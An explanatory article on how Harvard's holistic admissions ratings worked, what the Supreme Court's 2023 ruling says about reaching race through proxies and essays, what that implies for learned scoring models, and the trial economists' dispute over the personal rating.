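# Holistic admissions review, proxy variables and what the Harvard affirmative action ruling says about AI scoring systems

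## How did Harvard rate its applicants, and what is a proxy variable?

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions on June 29, 2023. Harvard College, the undergraduate school of Harvard University, chose its students by holistic review, in which admissions officers judged each applicant's whole file, including subjective qualities, instead of applying a fixed formula. They could consider race as one factor. Much of the trial concerned the personal rating, a score from 1 (best) to 6 for qualities such as integrity, kindness, courage and leadership. Harvard said race played no part in this rating, but Asian American applicants did worse on it than white applicants.

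Software that scores people can have a similar problem. A model that ranks job applicants or borrowers may have no field for race and still produce scores that correlate with race, because other information in the file correlates with it. The Harvard litigation left a detailed public record of how one institution turned files into ratings and how the two sides argued over whether race had influenced those ratings.

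### From the file to the decision

Harvard received about 35,000 applications for roughly 1,600 places in the class of 2019. Grades and test scores alone could not decide who got in, because more than 8,000 applicants had perfect grade averages and about 3,400 had a perfect mathematics score on the SAT, a standardized entrance test. The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, reported these figures in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2019).

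Forty admissions officers divided the applications by region and read them. Within a region, one officer, the "first reader", read every file from a given high school. First readers generally began with a summary sheet of two or three pages that already listed the applicant's test scores, grades, class rank, citizenship and, if disclosed, race. The same sheet had spaces for the ratings, so a reader writing down a personal rating could see the race of any applicant who had disclosed it, whatever the rules were about using it.

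The first reader gave six types of rating, adding plus and minus signs for finer grading. The descriptions below combine the trial court's account with that of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2020). They apply to the years that the parties' experts studied.

| Rating | What it measured | Meaning of a 1 | Meaning of a 3 | Could race count, on Harvard's account? |
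|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Grades, test scores, letters, academic work | Near-perfect record, perhaps original scholarship | Excellent grades, SAT sections from the mid-600s to low 700s | No |
| Extracurricular | Activities outside class | Truly unusual achievement | Solid participation, no special distinction | No |
| Athletic | Commitment to sport | Recruited varsity athlete | Active participation | No |
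| School support | Strength of each teacher's and counselor's letter | Strikingly unusual support | Above-average support | No |
| Personal | Character and likely contribution to the Harvard community | Outstanding | Generally positive | No |
| Overall | The reader's impression of the whole application | Exceptional, over 90% chance of admission | Solid contender, 20–40% chance | Yes |

Harvard did not use a formula to produce any of these ratings, and the overall rating was not a weighted sum of the others. The same number could also mean different things on different scales. A 5 or 6 for extracurricular activity could mean that the applicant had a job or family duties, while a 5 or 6 on the personal scale meant questionable or worrisome qualities. A personal 4 meant "bland or somewhat negative or immature."

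For the personal rating, readers relied mainly on essays, recommendations, accomplishments and the report from an interview with a Harvard graduate, but almost anything in the file could affect it. Only 0.03% of applicants received a personal rating of 1, the top mark, and Harvard admitted 69.6% of them. The ratings were only a starting point, and Harvard quite often admitted applicants with worse ratings over those with better ones.

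Each subcommittee then met for three to five days to review the applicants from its region. The first reader advocated for the candidates he or she favored. Some subcommittees projected a summary of each applicant, including race, on a screen during the discussion. The subcommittees sent their recommendations to the full committee of forty, which admitted applicants by majority vote and could also consider anyone a subcommittee had passed over.

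That vote usually left more than 2,000 provisional admits, too many for the class. In a step Harvard called the "lop", the committee listed admits it might remove, discussed them again and cut some. The list showed race, athletic rating, legacy status (whether a parent had attended Harvard) and an indicator of economic background. According to the District Court, it could also show gender. Before the cuts, the dean of admissions told the committee about the make-up of the class so far, which might include its racial composition.

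Throughout this process, Harvard used "tips", or plus factors that could get an applicant admitted. Applicants could receive a tip for race, unusual creative ability or coming from a particular part of the country. Harvard gave large tips to recruited athletes, legacies, children of faculty or staff, and applicants, mostly relatives of donors, on a special interest list kept by the dean. These four groups made up less than 5% of applicants and around 30% of those admitted.

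Harvard thus acknowledged considering race in the overall rating, in the subcommittees and in the full committee, including during the lop, but denied considering it in the personal rating. But its written reading procedures did not tell officers to leave race out of the personal rating until 2018, almost four years into the lawsuit. Harvard also accepted that experiences tied to race, such as facing and overcoming prejudice, could inform that rating, and the District Court found that some officers might take race into account indirectly in this way.

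### The lawsuit and its legal terms

The plaintiff, Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), is a nonprofit incorporated in July 2014 with Edward Blum as its president. When it sued Harvard on November 17 of that year, it had forty-seven members, including Asian Americans whom Harvard had rejected. Four claims reached trial: that Harvard intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans, that it balanced its classes by race, that it used race as more than a plus factor, and that it used race even though workable race-neutral alternatives existed.

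Judge Allison Burroughs heard the case without a jury in October and November 2018 and ruled for Harvard on every count in September 2019. The First Circuit upheld her judgment in November 2020. The Supreme Court then ruled against Harvard, deciding the case together with a parallel suit against the University of North Carolina (UNC).

SFFA sued under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal funds. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds UNC directly because it is a state university. The clause does not apply to Harvard, which is private, but Title VI does because Harvard takes federal money. The standards are the same in both cases. On the day of the ruling, Harvard's leaders wrote in a letter, reported in Harvard Magazine's *After Affirmative Action* (2023), that the Court had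 found their system did not comply with the equal protection principles embodied in Title VI.

Those principles include strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. An institution that sorts people by race must show that it is pursuing a compelling interest and that its means are narrowly tailored, so that it uses race no more broadly than the interest requires. *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (Anderson, 2024), a report for Congress, gives an example involving a scoring formula. The University of Michigan used to give every undergraduate applicant from an underrepresented minority 20 extra points, a fifth of the total that guaranteed admission. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck this down as too rigid. In a companion case, it upheld the admissions policy of the university's law school, which considered race flexibly within a holistic reading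 of each file.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. If a Harvard reader had lowered an applicant's personal rating because she was Asian American, as SFFA alleged readers did, that would have been disparate treatment.

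Disparate impact arises when a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. The rule excludes far more women than men, so the employer must show a substantial reason for it, such as the need to reach the top shelves. Rejected applicants can still win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative, such as providing a step stool, that serves the purpose about as well with a smaller disparity between the groups.

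SFFA could not sue Harvard for disparate impact because the Supreme Court had earlier read Title VI to rule out private suits on that theory. Federal agencies kept disparate impact in their own Title VI regulations, but the Department of Justice (2025) eliminated this liability from its rules in December of that year, and the U.S. Department of Education announced in July 2026 that it was rescinding several such provisions. Other statutes, including the one on employment, still allow disparate-impact claims. A private plaintiff who sues a college under Title VI has to prove disparate treatment, which is one reason the parties fought so hard over what determined the personal rating.

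Harvard's dean of admissions, William Fitzsimmons, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Weighing the future of Harvard admissions* (2023) that, after the ruling, readers would no longer have access to what applicants reported about their race on the application form. A spokesperson said in GBH's *In a post-affirmative action world, Harvard admits its first class discounting race* (2024) that the information would stay hidden until the admissions process had concluded.

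In February 2026 the Justice Department sued Harvard for its admissions records, to check that the college had stopped using race. A judge dismissed the suit in November on procedural grounds, as Rahman (2026) reported in *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*. The judge expressly left open whether Harvard has discriminated, and the government may refile.

### Scoring models and proxies

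A learned scoring model is software that fits a rule for scoring or ranking people to past data. Its inputs are features, the recorded facts about each person: a grade average, years of experience, the words of an essay. For the past cases the developer also supplies a training label, which is the outcome or rating that the model is to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. In the simplest kind of model the rule is a weighted sum,

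z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where each x is a feature and each b is a weight. Fitting means searching for the weights that bring the model's predictions as close as possible to the labels across all the past cases. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds one step and converts z into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

To score a new person, the model applies the same weights to that person's features. The user then sets a cut-off, such as interviewing everyone who scores above 0.7, or takes the highest-ranked people until the places run out. Larger models use a much more complex calculation than a weighted sum, but they also turn features into a score. So does a language model prompted to grade applications. Its features are the words of the file, and its scoring rule comes from the text and human feedback used to train it and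 from the wording of the prompt.

Harvard had simple models of this kind. In early 2013 Mark Hansen, an analyst in its Office of Institutional Research, fitted four rough logistic regressions to the records of applicants for the classes of 2007 through 2016. The label was whether Harvard had admitted the person, and the features were a limited set of variables that included race. Hansen built the models to study past admissions, and nobody used them to choose students. If he had used the personal rating as the label, the models would have estimated the score a Harvard reader was likely to give.

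A proxy variable is a feature that does not name a protected trait but is correlated with it and can stand in for it. For example, the language a family speaks at home can indicate national origin. IBTimes UK's *Harvard Bans Alumni from Mentioning Applicants' Race or Religion in Admissions Reports* describes training sessions, held after the ruling, in which the college told its volunteer interviewers to leave race, ethnicity, national origin, religion and references to home language out of their reports.

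A university can remove a field from its applicant data and still receive some of the same information elsewhere in the application. By the time of the trial, Harvard no longer received applicants' religious affiliation, but it still learned something about the beliefs of those who chose to write about them in their essays.

By a rough measurement from the trial record, about 67.8% of the athletes, legacies, staff children and interest-list applicants who received large tips were white, compared with 40.3% of all other applicants. Someone who knew only whether an applicant belonged to one of these favored groups could guess "white" and be right about two times in three if the applicant did, and two times in five otherwise. Membership in those groups is therefore a weak proxy for race, but several weak proxies together can allow a much better guess.

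The definition of a proxy doesn't require a bad motive. The District Court found that Harvard gave tips to legacies and the children of staff to promote the institution, for reasons unrelated to those groups' racial composition. A feature may correlate with race and also measure something the decision-maker has good reason to want. A correlation also doesn't establish whether race influenced a particular decision, since a reader or a model may give the feature no weight.

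Harvard's personal rating and a model's score each compress a long file into one number. Someone who sees only a personal 3 cannot tell whether it came from a dull essay, a lukewarm letter or a reader's stereotype, and a hiring model's score of 0.62 is no easier to interpret. In both cases, race may have affected the result even if it is not a stated criterion, for instance through a teacher's choice of words or a feature such as home language. Harvard's readers no longer see the answer to the race question but still see the rest of the file, so their position is now closer to that of a model without a race field. The question is when a number produced this way amounts to a decision based on race, and what evidence could show that it does.

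## What did the Supreme Court decide about reaching race indirectly?

Most of the Supreme Court's ruling concerns the open use of race. Harvard and UNC both acknowledged that race could affect whom they admitted, and the Court held that their programs violated the Equal Protection Clause. Only a short passage at the end of the majority opinion deals with indirect uses, and it is the part most relevant to a model with no race field.

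### The holding and its four grounds

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of six. He applied strict scrutiny to both programs, along with the limits set in earlier cases, chiefly *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the 2003 decision that upheld the University of Michigan law school's policy. He found four faults, and any one of them would probably have been enough to make a program unlawful, because he treated avoiding each as a requirement.

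Roberts faulted the programs partly because courts could not measure the universities' objectives. Harvard said racial diversity helped it train future leaders, prepare graduates for a pluralistic society, educate students better and produce new knowledge. Roberts called such goals commendable but asked how a judge could tell when Harvard had trained enough leaders to stop using race. By contrast, a judge can ask whether separating prisoners by race for a time will prevent violence, or whether back pay makes up for what a worker lost. Roberts also saw no clear link between the goals and the racial categories. The category "Asian" combined East and South Asians, and UNC's lawyer did not know how the university classified applicants from countries such as Jordan and Iran.

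The programs also used race as a negative. Harvard argued that preferring some applicants did not penalize the rest, just as preferring good musicians does not penalize applicants who play no instrument. Roberts replied that admissions are zero-sum, so a benefit to one group disadvantages another. He cited the First Circuit's finding that Harvard's consideration of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%.

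The third ground was stereotyping. Harvard described its policy to the Court in the 1970s by saying that "a black student can usually bring something that a white person cannot offer." Roberts thought this assumed that people of one race think alike, or at least think differently from everyone else.

Finally, the programs had no end point. In *Grutter*, the Court had said that race-conscious admissions must end at some time and that it expected them to be unnecessary after 25 years. Roberts noted that Black students made up between 10.0% and 11.7% of those admitted to every Harvard class from 2009 to 2018, and he took this as a sign that Harvard was managing the numbers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the makeup of the applicant pool had hardly changed either.

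### What the justices said about the personal rating

The Court did not find that Harvard had marked Asian Americans down on personality, though the ruling is commonly misread that way. Roberts mentioned Harvard's personal rating only when he listed the six scores that first readers gave. His reasoning rests on Harvard's acknowledged uses of race, which did not include that rating, so Harvard would have lost even if the rating had been entirely free of racial influence. The 11.1% figure describes the effect of considering race in the process as a whole. Roberts also noted that UNC's readers were more likely to give high personal ratings to underrepresented minority applicants than to white and Asian American ones, but he drew no conclusion from it.

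Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote a concurrence that Justice Clarence Thomas joined. He noted that Harvard was late to write down its rule against using race in the personal rating, but he set the point aside because Harvard conceded using race in the overall rating. Gorsuch also recounted SFFA's argument that Harvard had turned to "character" and other subjective criteria in the 1920s to limit the number of Jewish students without saying so, and that its modern holistic review worked similarly against Asian Americans. Harvard expressed regret for the earlier practice but denied any resemblance. Gorsuch thought Title VI made it unnecessary to decide how much Harvard discriminated or why.

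Thomas also recounted this history, writing that the Jewish share of Harvard's freshman class fell from 28% in 1925 to 12% in 1933.

Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the claim of discrimination against Asian Americans did not fit the *Grutter* framework and that the lower courts had not erred in rejecting it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson took no part in the Harvard case and dissented only in UNC's. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence focused on the time limit in *Grutter*. The majority never ruled on whether the personal rating let race influence admissions decisions, so any answer has to come from the trial evidence.

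### The essay passage

Roberts wrote that the opinion does not stop universities from considering an applicant's discussion of how race has affected his or her life, but he limited how they may use it. For example, a university that rewards a student for overcoming racial discrimination must be rewarding that student's courage and determination. If heritage or culture led a student to take on a leadership role, the reward must be for that student's own ability to contribute.

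The applicant's race may thus explain how a quality developed, but the university may reward only the quality itself. Suppose an applicant writes that classmates harassed her because of her race and that she responded by starting a support group. An admissions reader may credit her for starting the group, but not for the race that her story reveals.

The famous wording differs slightly from the opinion's. The New York Sun's *Biden Administration's Push To Preserve Racial Diversity in College Admissions* reported that many top universities were citing a line that begins "Nothing prohibits universities," and that Sarah Lawrence College would put it in an essay prompt. That line comes from the syllabus, a summary written by a Court official that is not part of the opinion. Roberts himself wrote, more cautiously, only that this opinion does not forbid the practice.

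Courage and leadership are also qualities that Harvard's personal rating scored. Under the passage, admissions officers therefore weigh race-related experience through the kind of subjective judgment where it is hardest for an outsider to tell credit for character from credit for race. Adam Feldman, who runs a blog of statistics on the Court, told The Washington Times (2023) that the ruling left a "big gap" on essays for lower courts to fill.

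Commentators have raised opposite concerns about how universities will respond to the ruling. Calleros (2025), in *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard*, fears that some will overreact and ignore any attribute rooted in racial experience. He advises them to define the traits they want, assess each applicant for them and document how they did so. Turley (2026), in *Former Georgetown Admissions Officer Discusses Use of Essays to Circumvent Affirmative Action*, alleges that admissions offices write prompts to make applicants reveal their race, then use the answers to reproduce the old results. If admissions offices are doing this, they are doing what Roberts forbids in his next sentences.

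### The warning and its source

Roberts wrote that universities may not rebuild the unlawful system "through application essays or other means." In support, he quoted *Cummings v. Missouri* (1867) that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly" and that the Constitution "deals with substance, not shadows."

*Cummings* was about a loyalty oath, not race or education. After the Civil War, Missouri adopted a constitution that required members of many professions, including the clergy, to swear that they had never supported or sympathized with the Confederacy. John Cummings, a Catholic priest, preached without taking the oath. A state court fined him $500 and jailed him until he paid.

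The US Constitution forbids states from punishing named people or groups by legislation without a trial, or punishing conduct that was lawful when it occurred. Missouri argued that it had punished nobody and had only set a qualification for certain occupations. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It reasoned that a law declaring all these clergymen guilty and barring them from preaching would clearly have been void, and that the oath had the same effect because it presumed a man guilty until he swore otherwise. Justice Stephen Field wrote that the only difference was that the lawmakers had disguised their purpose when they could have stated it openly.

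The essay warning is dictum, meaning a remark the Court did not need to decide the case, because neither university was on trial for using essays to get around a ban on considering race. Dictum does not formally bind lower courts, but they seldom ignore a considered statement by a Supreme Court majority. The principle behind the warning also dates back at least to *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), which Roberts cited several times. In that case, the Court struck down the enforcement of a San Francisco laundry ordinance that was neutral on its face but that officials used against Chinese owners. A university that deliberately disguises a racial preference would therefore be breaking settled law. Whether the warning adds anything to that law is open to dispute.

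### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the warning forbids a university from choosing essay prompts, neighborhoods or anything else to keep favoring applicants by race. A criterion adopted for another reason remains lawful, even if one group does better on it.

The best argument for this reading is that the opinions make little sense without it. Roberts quoted with approval *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which upheld a written test for police recruits even though Black applicants failed it far more often than white ones. The Court held that a disparity alone does not prove a discriminatory purpose. Gorsuch, who took the strictest view of Title VI, accepted that it covers only intentional discrimination. Kavanaugh noted that courts applying strict scrutiny ask whether race-neutral alternatives could serve the same interest. That inquiry would be pointless if every neutral alternative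 that produced a similar racial mix were also unlawful.

SFFA had proposed such an alternative for Harvard. It would have given disadvantaged applicants half the tip that recruited athletes received and ended the tips for children of donors, alumni and faculty. Gorsuch cited SFFA's evidence that this would nearly reproduce the existing racial composition with little effect on academic credentials. Sotomayor replied that under SFFA's model the number of Black students would fall by about 32%, and that fewer of those admitted would have high academic, extracurricular or athletic ratings. They were arguing about whether the plan would work, but SFFA's proposal would have been illegal if the law forbade any criterion that reproduces a school's racial composition.

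Thomas's concurrence also points this way, although he opposed any racial preference. He defended laws of the 1860s that helped "freedmen," a formally neutral category that he called an underinclusive proxy for race. He condemned later laws that explicitly aimed to discriminate against Black people by race "or a proxy for race." Both kinds of law used a category that correlated with race, so in his account they differed largely in purpose. He added that universities may give weight to an applicant's poverty or medical struggles, but may not use skin color "as a heuristic" by assuming that a Black applicant has faced hardship.

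On a broad reading, the warning covers any criterion that reproduces race, whatever the reason for choosing it. The best argument for this reading is that a ban doesn't change who gets in if a university can replace the race box with a few correlated facts and admit the same people. An applicant who loses a place that way loses as much as one who loses it because of the race box. Roberts also referred to results when he asked how race could be anything but a negative if some groups would gain more places without it. He stated no limit on the phrase "other means".

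Justice David Souter, a liberal, had made a similar point twenty years earlier about percentage plans, under which a state university admits the top students from every high school. In a passage quoted in Joshi's *Racial Indirection* (2019), he called the plans "just as race conscious" as Michigan's 20 extra points and complained that they concealed this. He was defending the points, but an opponent of racial preferences can use the same reasoning against the plans. After the 2023 ruling, Discourse Magazine's *The End of Race Preference in College Admissions?* predicted that universities would use characteristics correlated with race as a way around the ruling.

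An essay published by the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, argues that the decision applies far beyond admissions, to scholarships, government contracts and housing. But most of its examples are programs that openly named race or ethnicity. They show that the ruling covers many kinds of institution, but not whether it covers race-neutral criteria.

The narrow reading fits the opinions better. The broad reading has a serious practical problem, because very many criteria correlate with race to some degree. Gorsuch observed that Harvard's preferences for the children of donors, alumni and faculty are race-neutral on their face but benefit white and wealthy applicants the most. A rule against every correlated criterion would prohibit these preferences, which the Court did not strike down, and probably grades and test scores too.

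Violations are hard to prove. *The Goose and the Gander*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that statistics will not expose universities that secretly keep using race, so plaintiffs need direct proof of intent. It relies on *Davis* and on *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Court upheld a Georgia prisoner's death sentence despite a study of race in the state's death sentences. The article's conclusion is somewhat too strong, since *Davis* allowed judges to infer a purpose from all the circumstances, including a disparity, though a disparity by itself will rarely be enough.

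Yale's response to the ruling shows how the two readings differ. According to the Federalist Society essay, Yale began using data on economic mobility in each applicant's census tract within three months of the ruling, and said the decision "did not change our community's values." In the class admitted in 2024, the white share stayed about the same, the Hispanic, African American and Native American shares grew, and the Asian American share fell. A plaintiff would need to show that the tract data stood in for race under the broad reading, or that Yale chose the data for that purpose under the narrow one. The plaintiff could quote the statement about values, and Yale could answer that growing up in a poor area is relevant to evaluating an applicant of any race. Courts and federal agencies have since begun to examine such choices.

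### What the reasoning would mean for a scoring model

Roberts demanded measurable objectives because the universities were using race and had to justify it, so the demand does not apply to every score. On the narrow reading, a college owes no such justification if its model excludes race and any features chosen to stand in for it, even if the qualities it scores are vague. Private employers and lenders are mainly governed by other statutes.

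If a college included race as a feature in its scoring model, the model's weights would show the exact size of the preference, which Harvard never stated. That would not make the preference lawful. A fixed bonus like Michigan's 20 points was already unlawful before 2023, and since then a college has also needed a goal that a judge can measure. An accurate model would not meet that requirement. Even if it predicted past readers' ratings correctly nine times in ten, its accuracy would not show how many good citizens or leaders a particular racial mix produces.

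Individual treatment is harder to apply, because a learned model always judges a person by weights fitted to other people. Read literally, the requirement would rule out all statistical scoring, but Roberts objected specifically to generalizing from race. He wrote that treating people differently because of skin color is not like treating them differently because they come from a city or a suburb, or play the violin well or badly. A weight on violin playing is therefore a permitted generalization. But if a model combines several features into a guess at race and scores the applicant by that guess, it would be using Thomas's forbidden heuristic, even if nobody had recorded the applicant's color.

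The essay passage gives a more exact standard. Suppose a model fitted to past personal ratings has learned to add 0.3 points to any essay that mentions racial discrimination. An applicant who mentions an insult in passing would gain as much as one who describes how she organized her classmates after a similar incident. The first applicant has given no evidence of courage, so the model has rewarded a topic that correlates with race. To follow Roberts's examples, it would have to reward the organizing, and give just as much to someone who had organized classmates over a dangerous road.

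The Federalist Society essay describes a comparable change that the Small Business Administration had to make. The agency used to presume that business owners from listed ethnic groups were disadvantaged, which helped them win government contracts. A federal court rejected the presumption three weeks after the Harvard ruling. The agency now asks owners for a personal essay, in which race can be part of the story but not the sole criterion.

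The objection to racial balancing applies to models too. If a college kept adjusting a model's features and weights until the admitted class matched the previous year's racial shares, it would be pursuing the goal that Roberts condemned, even if race was not an input. Both readings would forbid that. They differ on whether a college that fits a model to predict graduation may keep using it after finding a racial disparity the college did not seek.

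Thomas praised objective grading scales because they offer a measure of achievement "that bigotry could not alter." A model trained on human readers' ratings does not provide such a scale, because its training labels include any bias those readers had.

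## Did Harvard's personal rating carry race into decisions?

The Supreme Court left this question open, so the best evidence on it comes from the trial, where two economists disagreed. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University testified for SFFA, and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Harvard. Both used the same records, which had hundreds of variables on about 150,000 domestic applicants to the classes of 2014 through 2019. Judge Burroughs called the statistics perhaps the most important evidence in the case and examined them at length in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019).

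Both sides kept arguing after the trial. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom published the analysis behind SFFA's case in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022). Kinsler had also consulted for SFFA, but SFFA did not fund the paper. Sixteen economists and statisticians, three of them Nobel laureates, defended Card's work before the Supreme Court in the *Brief of Professors of Economics as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondent* (Akerlof, Baum, Blank and colleagues, 2022).

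Outside the four groups that received large admissions preferences, such as athletes and legacies, Harvard admitted 5.13% of Asian American applicants and 4.89% of white applicants. SFFA argued that the Asian American applicants were stronger and should have been admitted at an even higher rate, and that low personal ratings held them back.

### The gap in the rating

Among applicants outside the favored groups, 17.6% of Asian Americans received a personal rating of 1 or 2, compared with 21.3% of white applicants, 19% of African Americans and 18.7% of Hispanics. Asian Americans did better than white applicants on the academic and extracurricular ratings.

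Arcidiacono sorted the applicants into ten equal groups by academic index, a number that combines test scores and high school grades. In the top tenth, 22.2% of Asian Americans received a strong personal rating, compared with 29.6% of white applicants, 34.2% of Hispanics and 47% of African Americans. Academic strength did not seem to lower applicants' personal ratings, because in every racial group those with better grades and scores also tended to get better personal ratings.

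Card objected that Harvard looks for much more than grades and scores. He ranked applicants by everything else in his admissions model and found 12% of white applicants in the top tenth, compared with 7.8% of Asian Americans. But his ranking included the favored groups, and it counted being a legacy or a recruited athlete as a non-academic strength. When Arcidiacono and colleagues made a similar ranking without those groups, Asian Americans did at least as well as white applicants. Burroughs thought Arcidiacono's comparison gave too much weight to grades and scores. She also noted that Card's comparisons of ratings accepted the personal rating as given, so any bias in it would carry over into his results.

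The economists agreed that regression was a better tool. A regression estimates how much each factor matters while holding the other measured factors constant. Arcidiacono fitted one that predicted the personal rating from race and many other factors, including grades, test scores, parents' education, neighborhood, type of high school, intended major, and applicants' ratings for activities, recommendation letters and alumni interviews.

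In this model, an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a personal rating of 2 or better. With the estimated effect of race removed, that chance rose to 21.6%. The difference of 3.8 percentage points is about as large as the raw gap between Asian American and white applicants, so the model's many controls did not account for that gap.

The result was also statistically significant at the 5% level, the standard both experts used. If race and the rating were unrelated among otherwise similar applicants, a gap at least this large would appear less than one time in twenty. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating. Burroughs therefore accepted that Asian American identity had a significant negative relationship with the personal rating, whichever reasonable set of measured characteristics was held constant.

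### What the regression left out

Harvard's answer was that the relationship came from factors missing from the data. Omitted-variable bias is the error in an estimated effect when a relevant factor correlated with it is left out of the regression. Essays are an example, because they strongly influenced the personal rating but the database had no measure of their quality. Suppose the chance of a strong personal rating is

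a + b × (Asian American) + c × (strong essay),

where each item in parentheses is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it does not. A regression without the essay term will not return b. It will return b + c × d, where d is the difference between the two groups in the share of applicants with strong essays. If readers ignored race completely, b would be zero. But suppose a strong essay raised the chance of a strong rating by 40 points, and 9.5 points fewer Asian Americans than similar white applicants wrote one. The regression would then report an effect of 0.40 × −9.5, or −3.8 points, which is the gap that Arcidiacono found.

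These essay figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But Card showed that Arcidiacono's model fitted the personal ratings poorly, which suggests that the model lacked important factors.

Card's most concrete evidence concerned recommendation letters, which were among the most important inputs to the personal rating. Harvard's readers scored each applicant's two teacher letters and one counselor letter, with lower scores being better. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white applicants had letter scores adding up to 7 or less, which meant very strong support, compared with about 37% of Asian Americans.

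This gap cannot explain Arcidiacono's result by itself, because his model already controlled for the letter scores. Card argued that one overall score hides what a letter says. One teacher may call a student the best mathematician in years, while another describes how a student looked after a struggling classmate. Both letters might earn a 2, but the letter about kindness would raise the personal rating more. If teachers tended to praise Asian American students for their intellect and white students for their character, the letter scores would not show the difference. Burroughs accepted this reasoning. It is plausible, but a gap in overall scores is only indirect evidence that the letters differed in content.

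Arcidiacono had also modeled other ratings and found that, with similar controls, Asian Americans received higher academic and extracurricular ratings than comparable white applicants. He attributed this advantage to strengths that the data did not record, rather than concluding that Harvard favored them. Akerlof and colleagues argue that the personal rating should be interpreted the same way, since unrecorded differences could lower one rating just as they raise another.

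Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that, as they add controls, the race effect moves toward zero on most ratings but away from zero on the personal rating. Akerlof and colleagues say that the personal-rating gap shrinks as Arcidiacono adds non-academic factors. Both could be right if academic controls widen the gap and non-academic controls then close part of it.

### When should one control for the rating?

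Whatever caused the gap, it mattered only if it affected who got in. Each economist tested this by fitting a model of Harvard's admission decisions, but they disagreed about whether to hold the personal rating constant. An invented example shows why that choice was difficult.

A college receives 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, with equal grades. Readers give a strong rating to 22% of group A and 18% of group B. The college then admits 30% of the applicants with strong ratings and 5% of the others, whichever group they belong to.

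| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a strong rating | 220 | 180 |
| Applicants with another rating | 780 | 820 |
| Admitted with a strong rating | 66 | 54 |
| Admitted with another rating | 39 | 41 |
| Total admitted | 105 (10.5%) | 95 (9.5%) |

In a regression that leaves out the rating, members of group B are one percentage point less likely to get in. The difference disappears when the regression controls for the rating, because both groups have admission rates of 30% for strong files and 5% for other files.

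Which regression is right depends on how the readers arrived at the ratings. If 220 applicants in group A and 180 in group B really showed the qualities the college wants, then the college rewarded those qualities equally in both groups, and the regression that includes the rating correctly shows no discrimination. Leaving the rating out would falsely show discrimination because of omitted-variable bias.

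But perhaps 220 applicants in group B also showed those qualities, and the readers gave 40 of them a lower rating because of their group. Each of the 40 then had a 5% chance of admission instead of 30%, so they lost 40 × 0.25 = 10 places. Controlling for the rating hides all of this discrimination, because it happened before the step that the regression examines. SFFA called this error "included variable bias."

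The table would be identical in both situations, so no regression on these figures can distinguish them. The truth could also be a mixture of the two. If the readers unfairly marked down only 20 applicants, group B lost five places. A regression without the rating would then overstate the discrimination, and one with the rating would detect none.

It is therefore right to control for a factor when it measures something the decision-maker may legitimately reward and the decision-maker's treatment of race has not altered it. If bias may have entered through that factor, controlling for it can conceal the bias. Both economists excluded Harvard's overall rating because race could openly affect it, and both included the academic rating. They disagreed about including the personal rating because they disagreed about whether race had influenced it.

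The right choice also depends on whose conduct is at issue. If a teacher writes a colder letter because a student is Asian American, a regression that controls for letters excludes the effect of the teacher's bias from the result. That is appropriate for a lawsuit about what Harvard's readers did, but not for a study of all the ways race had disadvantaged the student by the time Harvard decided.

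### Two models of admission

The personal rating was one of five main differences between the economists' models. Burroughs considered each difference and built her own version from the economists' choices.

| Modeling choice | Arcidiacono | Card | Burroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included | Considered both ways |
| The four favored groups | Left out | Included | Included |
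| Six years of applicants | One combined model | A model for each year | A model for each year |
| Effect of economic disadvantage may differ by race | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parents' occupation, intended career, staff interview | Left out | Included | Included |

Burroughs wanted the model to include the favored groups because they made up so much of the admitted class and went through the same basic process as other applicants. Arcidiacono conceded that Harvard had probably not discriminated against Asian Americans in those groups, and Burroughs thought it unlikely that Harvard would discriminate only against the rest. Arcidiacono and colleagues answer that more than 97% of Asian American applicants are outside the favored groups, and that academic and extracurricular ratings matter less for applicants within them. Athletes and donors' children may also escape a stereotype that hurts other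 applicants.

The dispute over parents' occupations was partly about bad data. The records listed 1,300 unemployed fathers for the class of 2017 and five for the class of 2018, evidently because the coding had changed. Arcidiacono therefore left the variable out. Burroughs thought Card had solved the problem by modeling each year separately, since nobody had shown that the coding was unreliable within a year.

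The models gave these results for Asian American applicants compared with similar white ones:

| Model | Personal rating | Average effect on chance of admission | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono's preferred model | Left out | −1.02 points | Yes |
| Arcidiacono's model with the rating added | Included | −0.54 points | Yes |
| Card's preferred model | Included | −0.05 points | No |
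| Card's model as Burroughs modified it | Included | −0.08 points | No |
| Card's model with the rating removed | Left out | −0.34 points | Yes |

To calculate an average effect, the economist uses the fitted model to estimate each applicant's chance of admission twice, once as an Asian American and once as a white applicant with the same file, and then averages the differences.

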